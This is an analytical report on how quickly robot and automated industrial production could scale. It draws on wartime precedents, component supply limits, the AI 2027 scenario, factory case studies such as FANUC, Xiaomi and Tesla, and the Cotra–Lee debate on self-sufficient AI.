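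The wartime figures therefore measure how fast an economy can redirect its resources. They are relevant to the first years of a shift towards automated industry, and they fit Binder's simulation, in which machinery output doubles within months while electricity takes years. They are weak evidence for the growth rate after full automation, when mines, steelworks and power stations would have to double along with the robots. Synthetic rubber is the closest test of that growth rate, because the United States had to build a new industry, but the builders got their steel and machinery from existing firms, and the chemical plants did not have to produce the equipment for new ones.

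### Factories and workers

Building new capacity takes time even with unlimited money. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic for an urgent project in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Western firms could save time by refitting car plants, as Ford did when it converted 3 million square feet in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicle production in eight to ten months. The Chinese times fit Binder's assumption that construction takes about a year, but the usual Western time is twice as long.

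Denain and Rivière base their estimate of how many factories the world would need on RoboFab, the American plant of the robot maker Agility. The plant covers 70,000 square feet and aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the rate for cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

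That estimate depends on output RoboFab has not achieved. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, the same 10 million humanoids would need about 250 Texas-sized plants. New lines normally start far below capacity, so the comparison with car plants is probably the better guide, but nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at that density.

The number of workers is similarly uncertain. By analogy with battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière expect that about 40,000 people would build the factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year, and 40,000 to 120,000 would staff them. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would give a total of almost 800,000, which is above the range for car plants. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people for their size.

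The need for assembly workers would not limit robot production for long. If one robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 200,000 robots, or 2 per cent of a year's output, could replace all 800,000 workers. Robots that built robots would therefore speed up growth mainly by constructing factories and making components, which take more time and labour than final assembly.

### Reducers and other components

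An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and a robot's joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Most humanoids contain 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million high-precision planetary reducers a year, the type that suits load-bearing joints such as the hips, and Denain and Rivière's reference robot uses six. That allows

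3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

They repeat the division for other parts.

| Component | Humanoids per year that present supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears, used in wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
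| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the world's whole supply of these parts, which other industries also need. If half the planetary reducers went to other industries, the ceiling would be 250,000. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that robot production would hardly affect their supply.

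Output could double five times from its 2025 level before reaching a ceiling of 500,000 robots a year, or a little over three times from the likely 2026 total. If output doubled every eight months, makers would reach the ceiling about two years after 2026 unless suppliers expanded.

Suppliers can probably expand reducer production. Making reducers to micrometre tolerances is demanding but far easier than making chips, and it doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand. But reducers are only the first limit, and a tenfold rise in their output would support 5 million humanoids a year only if output of torque sensors and encoders also quadrupled and output of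 roller screws more than tripled. Denain and Rivière caution that public data on these parts is scarce and that they have probably underestimated current supply.

Better hands would need more reducers, so the present supply would be enough for fewer robots. The reference robot has simple hands, whereas the current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators in each hand. Denain and Rivière think that such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. The reference robot has 22 (six planetary, four cycloidal and, by their figures, 12 strain wave), so tripling would add 44. If the extra ones were all strain wave gears, present supply would be enough for about 210,000 robots a year. Simple grippers would avoid this problem and are good enough for many warehouse jobs.

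### Possible output by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario in which current trends continue until the end of 2027 and demand then surges. They assume that the doubling time for humanoid production lengthens to nine months before the surge, so output is about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. Three years of growth at the faster rates of their precedents would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

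The need for factories and components lowers the estimate. Manufacturers would spend most of 2028 building plants, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. The table gives annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
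| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

For humanoids, the first range means a doubling every 9 to 12 months from the end of 2027, and the second every 6 to 8 months, both within the wartime range. Without a surge in demand, forecasters expect much less. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts a little over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, with growth averaging nearly 95 per cent a year.

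Epoch has also released questions on the future of robotics with Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Epoch's own ranges are conditional on robots becoming far more capable by the end of 2027, so low output in 2030 would not refute them if that did not happen. The ranges also exclude the effect of robots building robots, which makes them conservative. Denain and Rivière expect this effect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production, because humanoids could help build factories and make components.

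### Converting car plants

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much faster expansion. AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones without the usual regulations, and AI systems direct human workers there through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories, and most of the new capacity goes into further expansion. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

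The argument starts from the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks. The scenario assumes that superintelligent managers could make such a switch about five times faster. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, that AI would learn to control robots very quickly and that manufacturing them would be harder. He would start with car plants because cars and robots use similar components and materials.

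The target of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is much less extreme if many of the robots are simpler than humanoids. If they were all humanoids, output would have to rise 60-fold in a year from the 200,000 in Epoch's scenario, doubling about every two months. At the wartime growth rates of American fighter planes and synthetic rubber, a 60-fold rise would take 2.7 to 4 years. But Kokotajlo also has in mind factory, mining and construction robots. If the starting point includes quadrupeds and robotic arms, it is about 1.4 million a year. Output would then have to rise less than ninefold, which would take 1.4 to 2.1 years at the same wartime rates.

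The fivefold speed-up is a guess, as *AI 2027* acknowledges. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander cites Willow Run, a factory that Ford built for the US government. It was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. Alexander says the scenario compresses a three-year change into one year, and admits that he is sceptical. Willow Run already had almost unlimited money and government support, so superintelligent managers would have to find most of the time savings in design, training, construction and the delivery of machinery. Willow Run was also a new plant, so it illustrates rapid construction more than conversion.

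In 2026, Tesla replaced a car line at Fremont, California, with a line for its Optimus robot. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the last cars left the line in early May and that Tesla announced the start of robot production on 21 October, five and a half months later. Clearing out the old equipment took 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla designed the new line to make a million robots a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that most of the equipment was already in place, but he expected output to grow slowly at first and to take at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week.

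The conversion will therefore take about a year and a half if all goes well, even though Tesla already had a prototype. To match the scenario, superintelligent managers would have to finish a dozen such conversions within a year. They could probably shorten the testing and redesign. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla must still make some 10,000 components and production parts work reliably, and that it has limited access to rare-earth magnets from China. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report that the robots' hands break and that suppliers can't keep up. Better design could fix the hands, but it could solve a magnet shortage only by removing the need for magnets.

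Lambert put output in September at several hundred robots a week. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. To reach it, Tesla would have to double its output every two and a half to three months, nearly as fast as the scenario requires. But Tesla would be increasing output on a line it has already equipped, and growth at that pace would end when the line reached capacity.

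The strongest claims about converting car plants to make robots come from comparing weights. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd puts world car production at about 90 million a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. If converted plants made half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could produce about 840 million a year. Todd thinks output could reach a billion within five years, though it might take much longer. Car plants have the floor space and presses, but they don't make the planetary reducers these robots would need. At six per robot, 840 million robots would need 5 billion reducers, about 1,700 times current world production.

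Readers raised similar objections in the online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*. Robots have far more motors and joints per kilogram than cars, so they need more machine time, and Todd agreed that he should have halved his estimate to account for this. He also passes on a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium production. *AI 2027* describes a smaller output of a million robots a month. If all were humanoids, suppliers would have to make 24 times as many planetary reducers as today. Denain and Rivière consider such an increase plausible over three years, but the scenario allows one year.

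*AI 2027* also claims that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, partly because a car plant makes its own weight in cars in less time than that. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it would take under five months to make its own weight in cars.

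This comparison leaves out the steelworks, battery factories and mines that supply the plant. If they weighed four times as much as the plant, it would take about two years to make the combined weight in cars. Cars are also easier to make than the presses and machine tools that a second plant would need. Binder's calculation, which includes suppliers, is much better evidence for a doubling time of one year.

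Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect even faster growth at first, because the zones could buy materials and equipment from the human economy. As in the wartime examples, the zones would grow by diverting resources from other uses. Growth would slow once they needed more than other firms could sell them, unless by then they had built their own mines, power stations and component factories.

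## What automated factories have achieved so far

A "lights-out" factory runs with nobody on the production floor, so its owners could switch off the lights. In practice, the term usually refers to part of a plant that runs this way part of the time. Machines may work alone overnight or for several weeks, but people still build the factory, bring materials, repair equipment, inspect products that may be faulty and prepare the line for new products.

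### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese company, makes industrial robots and the controllers and motors that drive machine tools. At its main site near Mount Fuji, robots assemble other robots around the clock. Fritz, Seiwert and Reimann (2018) reported that FANUC was making 7,000 robots a month with few supervisors, who needed a green band on the gripper to tell the working robots from those under construction. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an earlier tour, when over 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories at the site. The visitors could see only one worker, who seemed to be cleaning or oiling the machines.

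Machining, the cutting of metal parts to shape, can run unattended for weeks. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* dates the company's first unmanned night-time machining to 1980, and its first robot cells that could run alone for 720 hours, or 30 days, to 2002. A cell that finishes a part every ten minutes needs 4,320 metal blanks to run that long, so it depends on automatic storage and delivery as well as on robots. The journal article *Direct input and output system* calls this material handling an integral part of the unmanned factory.

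FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. The robots use cameras to pick raw parts out of a jumbled bin. If a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of stopping. Robots also remove the rough edges that cutting leaves, but FANUC still finds it difficult to automate visual inspection and screw checks.

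Assembly needs more people. According to FANUC (2026), robots do all the assembly and testing of the amplifiers that power its motors, but workers still help assemble spindles and the heavy units of moulding machines. Soft parts are a particular problem. In a trial that Fritz and colleagues describe, a robot lifted a heavy bundle of cables to a half-built robot, then prompted a worker to fasten the bundle.

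FANUC's first attempt at full automation shows how long the last steps can take. In 2000 it opened a factory to cut, bend, weld and paint steel cabinets without operators. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* reports that parts handling was inefficient and the line had minor stoppages. Engineers improved the layout and added robot vision in a second building in 2011, added automatic checks on bends and welds in a third in 2016, and re-equipped the first in 2022. After 22 years, their goal was to run the equipment for long hours "with minimal staff".

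Each robot the company made in 2018 still took about 60 hours of human work, by a rough estimate. The company had about 7,200 employees that year and made robots at a rate of 84,000 a year. The estimate assumes that two-fifths of the employees worked on robots, in line with the robot division's recent share of sales. It covers design, sales and administration as well as production, but not suppliers' work.

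FANUC makes an unusually large share of its product itself, including controllers, motors, motor sensors and control cabinets. It casts, presses, machines and paints many of the parts, but buys other components from several suppliers and keeps stocks in case a supplier fails. It employs over 2,300 people worldwide in service and support because customers' robots need repairs for decades.

Robots have built robots at FANUC for many years without causing rapid growth. Between the years ending in March 2017 and March 2025, the company's sales and workforce both grew by about half, so sales per employee hardly changed. In the year ending in March 2025, it spent 40 billion yen on buildings and equipment, less than the 46 billion yen of depreciation on its existing assets. Demand was one limit on growth. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported that when FANUC built its 750,000th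 robot, it was making about 8,000 a month but had capacity for 11,000. Automated production leads to fast growth only if somebody buys the extra machines or the owners use them to expand production.

### A phone every six seconds

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, opened a phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing in February 2024. It cost 2.4 billion yuan ($343 million) and can make 10 million phones a year (Duc 2026, *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*). Xiaomi describes the plant as 81 per cent automated. In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt, who toured the plant at the company's invitation, compares one of its lines with a conventional one. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it, on the assumption that all the employees work at the same time.

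| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Employees | 450 | 220 |
| Human work per phone | 90 minutes | 22 minutes |

If the company's figures are right, the line has cut the labour needed to assemble a phone to a quarter of what it was. The same number of workers could then assemble up to four times as many phones, an increase of two doublings, but this gain applies only to assembly.

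A line that finishes a phone every six seconds makes 600 an hour. Duc reports 11 lines running around the clock, which at that speed would make 58 million phones a year, almost six times the plant's stated capacity of 10 million. Either the lines run far below their top speed on average or most of them do only part of the job. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* also corrects a claim of one phone per second. Ten million phones a year is one every 3.15 seconds for the entire factory.

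People load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. They also clean camera lenses under a microscope, respond to alarms and maintain the machines. Switching a line to a new model takes ten hours, down from a week.

The closure of Xiaomi's smartphone factory, meaning the share of its own inputs that it makes, is much lower than its degree of automation. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports that Xiaomi developed 96.8 per cent of the hardware itself, but this appears to refer to the factory's equipment, not the phones' parts. The factory assembles phones from chips, screens and batteries made in other plants.

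Xiaomi's car factory is also less automated than headlines suggest. It finishes a car every 76 seconds with over 700 robots, but the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT) claims full automation only for "key processes" such as die casting. Most factories gain far less from automation than these showcases do. China counts 35,000 basic "smart factories" and over 7,000 at higher levels, and Shenzhen Government Online puts their average gain in production efficiency at 22 per cent.

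### General Motors and Tesla

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one. Managers at General Motors (GM) blamed wages. According to a University of Texas account, GM spent $42 billion between 1980 and 1987 re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones.

GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 and had 260 robots and 50 automatic vehicles for carrying parts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. The University of Texas' *Results* reports that some robots smashed into cars or damaged each other, while others fitted the wrong equipment or sprayed paint everywhere. The vehicles often broke down. Computers monitored the line but produced more data than workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots in time.

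These were technical failures, but GM had also misjudged why Toyota was ahead. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in the 1980s that two of GM's newest and most automated plants employed substantially more people and were less productive than many older factories. GM and Toyota's jointly owned plant in Fremont, California, did far better with little new technology. University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* attributes this to Toyota's managers, who simplified job categories, organised workers into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a problem. Robots could not have provided those improvements, and they made some of GM's problems harder to find.

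GM showed that a factory could run with very few workers. Its demonstration plant in Saginaw, Michigan, employed 42 people over two shifts and had $52 million of equipment, or about $1.2 million per worker. That much capital would slow the growth of a self-expanding industry unless the plant's output was also very high.

Tesla later took over the Fremont factory and repeated some of GM's mistakes there. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week in 2018, but by the spring it was making fewer than half that many (IMD, *Tesla’s problem*). Elon Musk had boasted of pushing robots to work so fast that nobody could see them move. In April 2018 he blamed "excessive automation" for part of the delay (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that had never worked properly, according to a press report in the AI Incident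 Database.

Tesla spent months automating a step in which a robot laid a fluffy mat on each battery pack. The robot often failed to pick up the mat or put it in the wrong place, and each failure held up the machines around it. Engineers then tested a battery without the mat, found that it was no noisier, and dropped the step.

Tesla did not give up on automation, though. Its worst bottleneck, Entrepreneur reported, was battery module production in Nevada, and its German engineering subsidiary designed a new automated line to fix it. Tesla's experience is therefore evidence against automating everything at once, before engineers understand the process, but much weaker evidence that the work can't be automated.

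An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, quoted in Business Standard, concluded more broadly that "automation in final assembly doesn't work", as Volkswagen and GM had already found. That fairly summarized the record in 2018, but firms are still testing that conclusion. In 2026 GM installed about 50 FANUC arms to help attach components to vehicles at Factory Zero, its renamed Hamtramck plant, according to Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers*.

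### When people are cheaper

Adidas wanted its two Speedfactories, highly automated plants in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, to make running shoes close to its customers. It planned for each plant to make about half a million pairs a year, compared with some 400 million pairs from its suppliers. The machines did make shoes, but in November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both plants and use some of the technology at suppliers in Vietnam and China, where it expected to make better use of capacity and offer more varied designs. The decision was mainly about costs and flexibility, so it is weak evidence about what the machines could do.

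Vernon argues in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that robots may be unprofitable even when they work, because a robot arm shifts labour instead of eliminating it. The factory needs fewer hourly workers but more programmers, technicians and installers, whose wages usually cost far more than the arm. This would explain why China installs so many robots despite its lower wages, since it has a surplus of engineers, while American engineers are scarce and expensive.

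Suppose a robot arm replaces a worker who costs $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, which saves $50,000. If a programmer at $100 an hour needs two weeks to prepare the arm for each new product, every change costs $8,000. Six changes a year would cost $48,000, almost the whole saving, before paying for the arm itself. A robot that makes the same weld for five years avoids these repeated programming costs, which is why robots are common in car body shops and rare in workshops that take small orders.

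AI could change this calculation even if the robot itself changes little. If software could prepare the arm in an hour instead of two weeks, six changes would cost a few hundred dollars. The older cases are a poor guide to machines that adapt, because they come from a period when engineers had to program each motion in advance and a misplaced part could stop the line.

### General-purpose robots on trial

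Several firms are testing humanoid robots that learn tasks instead of repeating programmed motions. Most of the published results come from the robots' makers. Figure, an American company, ran a trial of about eleven months at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for over 1,250 hours, in ten-hour weekday shifts, and loaded over 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The job required a robot to complete each cycle in 84 seconds and to place over 99 per cent of parts correctly. The forearm failed more often than any other component of the robot.

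The 1,250 hours were real production work, but they covered only one task and a short period. A machine running nonstop would reach that total in 52 days, and FANUC's machining cells can run unattended for more than half that long.

UBTECH, a Chinese company, says its humanoids are 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. At that speed, a robot working all 168 hours of the week would do as much as 1.3 to 2.1 people working 40 hours each. Binder assumes a robot would do the work of about four people. Robots this slow would make machine labour two or three times as expensive as he expects, but he finds fast growth even if such labour costs ten times as much.

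Reliability matters more, because a person who has to watch a robot or correct its mistakes is still doing part of the work. Xiaomi's phones go through more than 200 steps, and 99 per cent of them have no faults. If an error at any step would spoil the phone, each step can fail only about once in 20,000 attempts. A robot that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete only 13 per cent of phones without an error.

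A machine can make more mistakes if it can detect them and try again, as FANUC's cells do when a camera misses a part. But the retries have to work almost every time. A robot that finishes a cycle every 84 seconds completes about 31,000 cycles in 720 hours, and to run alone for that long it would have to fix every fault itself. A robot with a 99 per cent success rate in trials may therefore be useful in a staffed factory, but that rate is still far below what unattended production requires.

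### Tracing the labour in a robot arm

Even a robot factory with no workers would depend on the people who make its parts. Suppose a manufacturer uses 60 hours of human work per robot arm, as FANUC seems to, and spends $15,000 per arm on parts, materials and services. If three-fifths of that money eventually pays wages averaging $30 an hour, the supply chain uses another 300 hours of work per arm, five times as much as the manufacturer.

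The table divides these hours by assuming that each supplier spends half its income on its own suppliers, and it follows one part of the arm, the reducer in a joint. The last column shows how far output could rise with the same workforce if machines took over that stage and every stage above it, and the displaced workers could all move to the remaining stages.

| Stage | Examples of work people still do | Hours per arm | Possible rise in output |
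|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Fastening cables, inspection, repairs, design | 60 | 1.2-fold |
| Reducer manufacturer | Setting up machines, checking gears | 150 | 2.4-fold |
| Workshops that make housings, seals and cutting tools | Loading machines, preparing quotes, packing | 75 | 4.8-fold |
| Steelworks and foundries | Maintaining furnaces, moving materials | 38 | 9.6-fold |
| Mines, power stations and all other suppliers | Driving, drilling, repairs at remote sites | 38 | No labour limit |

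The hours are illustrative, but the pattern would be similar for most complex products. Automating the robot factory alone would raise maximum output by only a fifth. Engineers would have to automate four stages to raise it almost tenfold, and each stage includes many more firms and processes than the one above it.

Small workshops may be the hardest to automate. Vernon notes that a single car can contain tens of thousands of parts, and that many of the firms making parts in small numbers work in what he calls "glorified sheds". They have little capital and no staff who could program a robot. Much of their cost comes from office work such as quoting, programming and billing. SendCutSend, an American company that cuts sheet metal to order, has automated most of this office work, and a part may now take only a few minutes of human work, mostly loading sheets into machines and handling the parts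 afterwards. AI could therefore remove much of the labour in these firms before robots can do the rest.

People also carry knowledge between the stages. Denain and Rivière observe that Chinese suppliers, robot makers and their customers work in the same industrial districts, which lets them revise parts much faster than their more dispersed Japanese competitors. An automated supply chain would need another way to detect that a gear had failed in a customer's robot and to change how the supplier cuts it.

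The table leaves out the work of building the factories and installing their machines. At present this adds little labour per robot arm, since FANUC spends only about 5 per cent of its sales on buildings and equipment. But an industry that doubled every year would have to build as much factory capacity each year as it already had. If people still had to do that work, the human hours per robot would rise as growth began to speed up.

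## How research and engineering would pace automation across supply chains

Removing the last people from a supply chain would take thousands of separate engineering projects. In a typical project, engineers design a way to do a job without people and test it on real materials. They order or build the equipment, install it and get it running. Then they trace faults, often for months, until the process is reliable enough to run unattended. People who expect gradual expansion think this work would set the pace of growth even if AI could think much faster than humans.

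### What faster thinking can shorten

AI could speed up the thinking in these projects, but engineers would still wait for physical processes to finish. An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung chip plant in the United States gives typical waiting times in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. In the table, a wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips, and yield is the share of finished products that work.

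| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations and drawings | Measurements that nobody has made yet |
| Physical trials | Planning and analysis | Processing a wafer, which can take months |
| Equipment | Redesign and scheduling | Assembling one of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, 4–5 months |
| Construction and commissioning | Planning and fault-finding | Concrete curing, about a month; test-running equipment, weeks or months |
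| Yield improvement | Finding the causes of defects | Repeated production runs (the whole step has taken 1–2 years for advanced chips) |

These figures may be unreliable because the engineer wrote the post with heavy help from an AI model, and the post gives the printing machines' yearly output as 65 in one passage and four times that in another.

If a process needs six rounds of trials, each with three months of production and one month of analysis, the trials take two years. Instant analysis would shorten that to 18 months. Choosing better trials would help more. An AI that analyzed results instantly and needed only three rounds would finish in nine months.

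A laboratory where AI chose the experiments and robots ran them day and night would face the same limit. With 100 test rigs, it could finish 100 independent one-month trials in a month. If each set of ten trials depended on the results of the previous set, the work would take ten months, no matter how many rigs it had.

Long production times slow development because engineers must wait for the result of every trial. They matter less once a process works, because a growing industry can start more wafers in advance.

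The Samsung engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14 per cent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent, even with capable humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five. The engineer calls this a guess, and it covers only the next two or three years. A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, so even excellent decisions would have little time to show results in that period, which makes the estimate weak evidence about the following decade.

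### A chip process and two battery plants

The last steps of starting up a factory can still take years. When Lip-Bu Tan became Intel's chief executive in early 2025, yields from 18A, its newest chip process, were low and unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026). Intel began low-volume production in Oregon in late 2025. In 2026 its finance chief said that some wafers still produced far fewer working chips than others, and the company did not expect industry-standard yields until 2027.

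Later reports were more favourable. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) cites an analyst's note from July that described production as stable. In November, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported a yield of 70 per cent. The reports are hard to compare because yield depends on both chip size and the number of defects. But even on the analyst's account, Intel needed well over a year to get from poor yields to steady production. It will have to repeat much of this work for its next process, which it plans to have in volume production for outside customers in 2029.

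Ola Electric, an Indian scooter maker, has struggled to make its own battery cells. Mint's *Bhavish Aggarwal's battery-cell bet runs into trouble* reports that yields were about 60 per cent in May 2025, when the company promised 80 per cent within months. They reached about 80 per cent by August 2026. Ola then paused production to expand the plant, and in November yields for the same type of cell were 70 to 75 per cent. The company now aims for around 90 per cent by March 2027, 22 months after yields were about 60 per cent.

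An energy researcher told Mint that viable plants usually achieve yields of 90 to 95 per cent, but Ola claims in Business Today's *Ola Electric expects homegrown LFP cells to match import costs* (2026) that its cells cost no more than bought ones at a yield of about 70 per cent. Low yields waste capacity, because a plant must start 1.67 cells for every good one at a 60 per cent yield, compared with 1.11 at 90 per cent.

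The drop in yield after the expansion matters for hypergrowth, because an industry that doubles every year always has half its capacity in its first year of use. If new lines yield 65 per cent in that year and 90 per cent afterwards, the industry averages 77.5 per cent. Its equipment then produces 14 per cent less than if every line were mature, which would slow hypergrowth but not prevent it.

Getting a plant to start production can take longer than improving its yield. Hyundai and the Korean battery maker SK On announced a $5 billion plant in Georgia in December 2022, and it made its first cells in June 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *SK and Hyundai open new $5B EV battery plant northwest of Atlanta* (2026). The companies had planned to begin in 2025. Kothari adds in *Hyundai’s $5 Billion EV Battery Plant In Georgia Powers Up* that weak demand for electric cars makes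 it unclear when the plant will reach full output. So the three and a half years before production don't measure engineering time alone, and companies building a plant during an industrial boom would have more reason to hurry.

### An illustration with 400 processes

A simple model shows how delays in individual projects combine. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 processes in a supply chain still need people, and that a separate team works on automating each one. The teams start together and work independently. Each project takes a year on average, with an exponential distribution, so an unfinished project's chance of success in the next month is the same however long the team has already worked on it.

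Half the processes are then automatic after 0.7 years and 95 per cent after 3 years. While *n* processes remain, the next success comes after 1/*n* years on average, so the expected time until the last one is

1/400 + 1/399 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 6.6 years.

The last 20 of the 400 processes take 3.6 of the expected 6.6 years. If every process has its own team, increasing the number of processes to 4,000 raises the expected total to only 8.9 years.

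The number of teams matters more. In the next table, each team moves on to another process when it finishes one.

| Teams | Half the processes automated | 95 per cent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.7 years | 3.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 4.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 40 | 5 years | 9.7 years | 13.3 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 38 years | 42 years |

With ten teams, the shortage of engineers limits the pace of automation, so AI that could do engineering would speed it up enormously. The hardest processes become the limit once there are 400 teams, and adding more helps only if they try different solutions to the same problem. Three fully independent attempts at each process would cut the expected time to finish from 6.6 to 2.2 years. Real attempts would save less time, since all three might have to wait for the same kind of wear test.

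The model probably understates how much difficulty varies. If project times still averaged one year but followed a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 in the logarithm of the time, some projects would take many times longer than others. Half the processes would be automated within four months and 95 per cent within 3.8 years, but there would be an even chance that the last one took more than 26 years. Rapid early progress would therefore be a poor guide to when the last workers could leave.

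Dependence between processes causes further delay. If the 400 processes fall into five stages of 80, and no team can start on a stage until every process in the previous one is automatic, the expected time rises to about 25 years. If each process has to wait for only one process in the previous stage, the expected time is about 12 years.

The 25-year case is too pessimistic for most supply chains, because people can keep doing one stage while machines take over another. Similarly, a solar factory in Georgia was already assembling panels at full capacity when it had only just begun making solar cells, an earlier stage, according to PV Tech's *Qcells begins solar cell production at 3.3GW vertically integrated US facility*. Progress in different stages is more likely to be linked when many projects need the same missing tool, such as a robot hand with a good sense of touch.

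### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

The 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee is largely about how long these last projects would take. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra argues that "AGI" has become too vague to forecast and proposes self-sufficiency, her test for full automation, as a more concrete milestone. She thinks AI might reach it within five years and probably will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening.

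Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. She notes that AI companies already automate their own research as fast as they can, and could buy or replace slow suppliers. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the work by then. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power stations, where AI companies have little experience and permits take time.

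In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to be automated before physical production. Within a couple of years, AI systems could continue AI research without people, though badly. A couple of years after that, they would contribute more to the research than people do, and within another year people would only slow it down. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far fewer examples than today's systems need, so automating production would mostly mean building and deploying enough robots. Her minimum standard for automated production requires only that machines make some progress without people, so an AI population could be self-sufficient and still grow slowly.

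**Tacit knowledge.** Cotra and Lee disagree about how much unwritten knowledge AI would have to recover. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a specific machine working. Cotra replies that firms would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating those specialists' work would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes. Lee's example is more extreme than gradual automation, in which the specialists would still be there to answer questions.

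**Robot skill.** Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, because picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force and a human hand has far better sensors than a robot's. A human body can also work for decades and heal small injuries. He also cites delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them but were still uncommon six years later, even though the company that made them had grown. Similarly, driverless cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly long before they were reliable enough to use without a driver.

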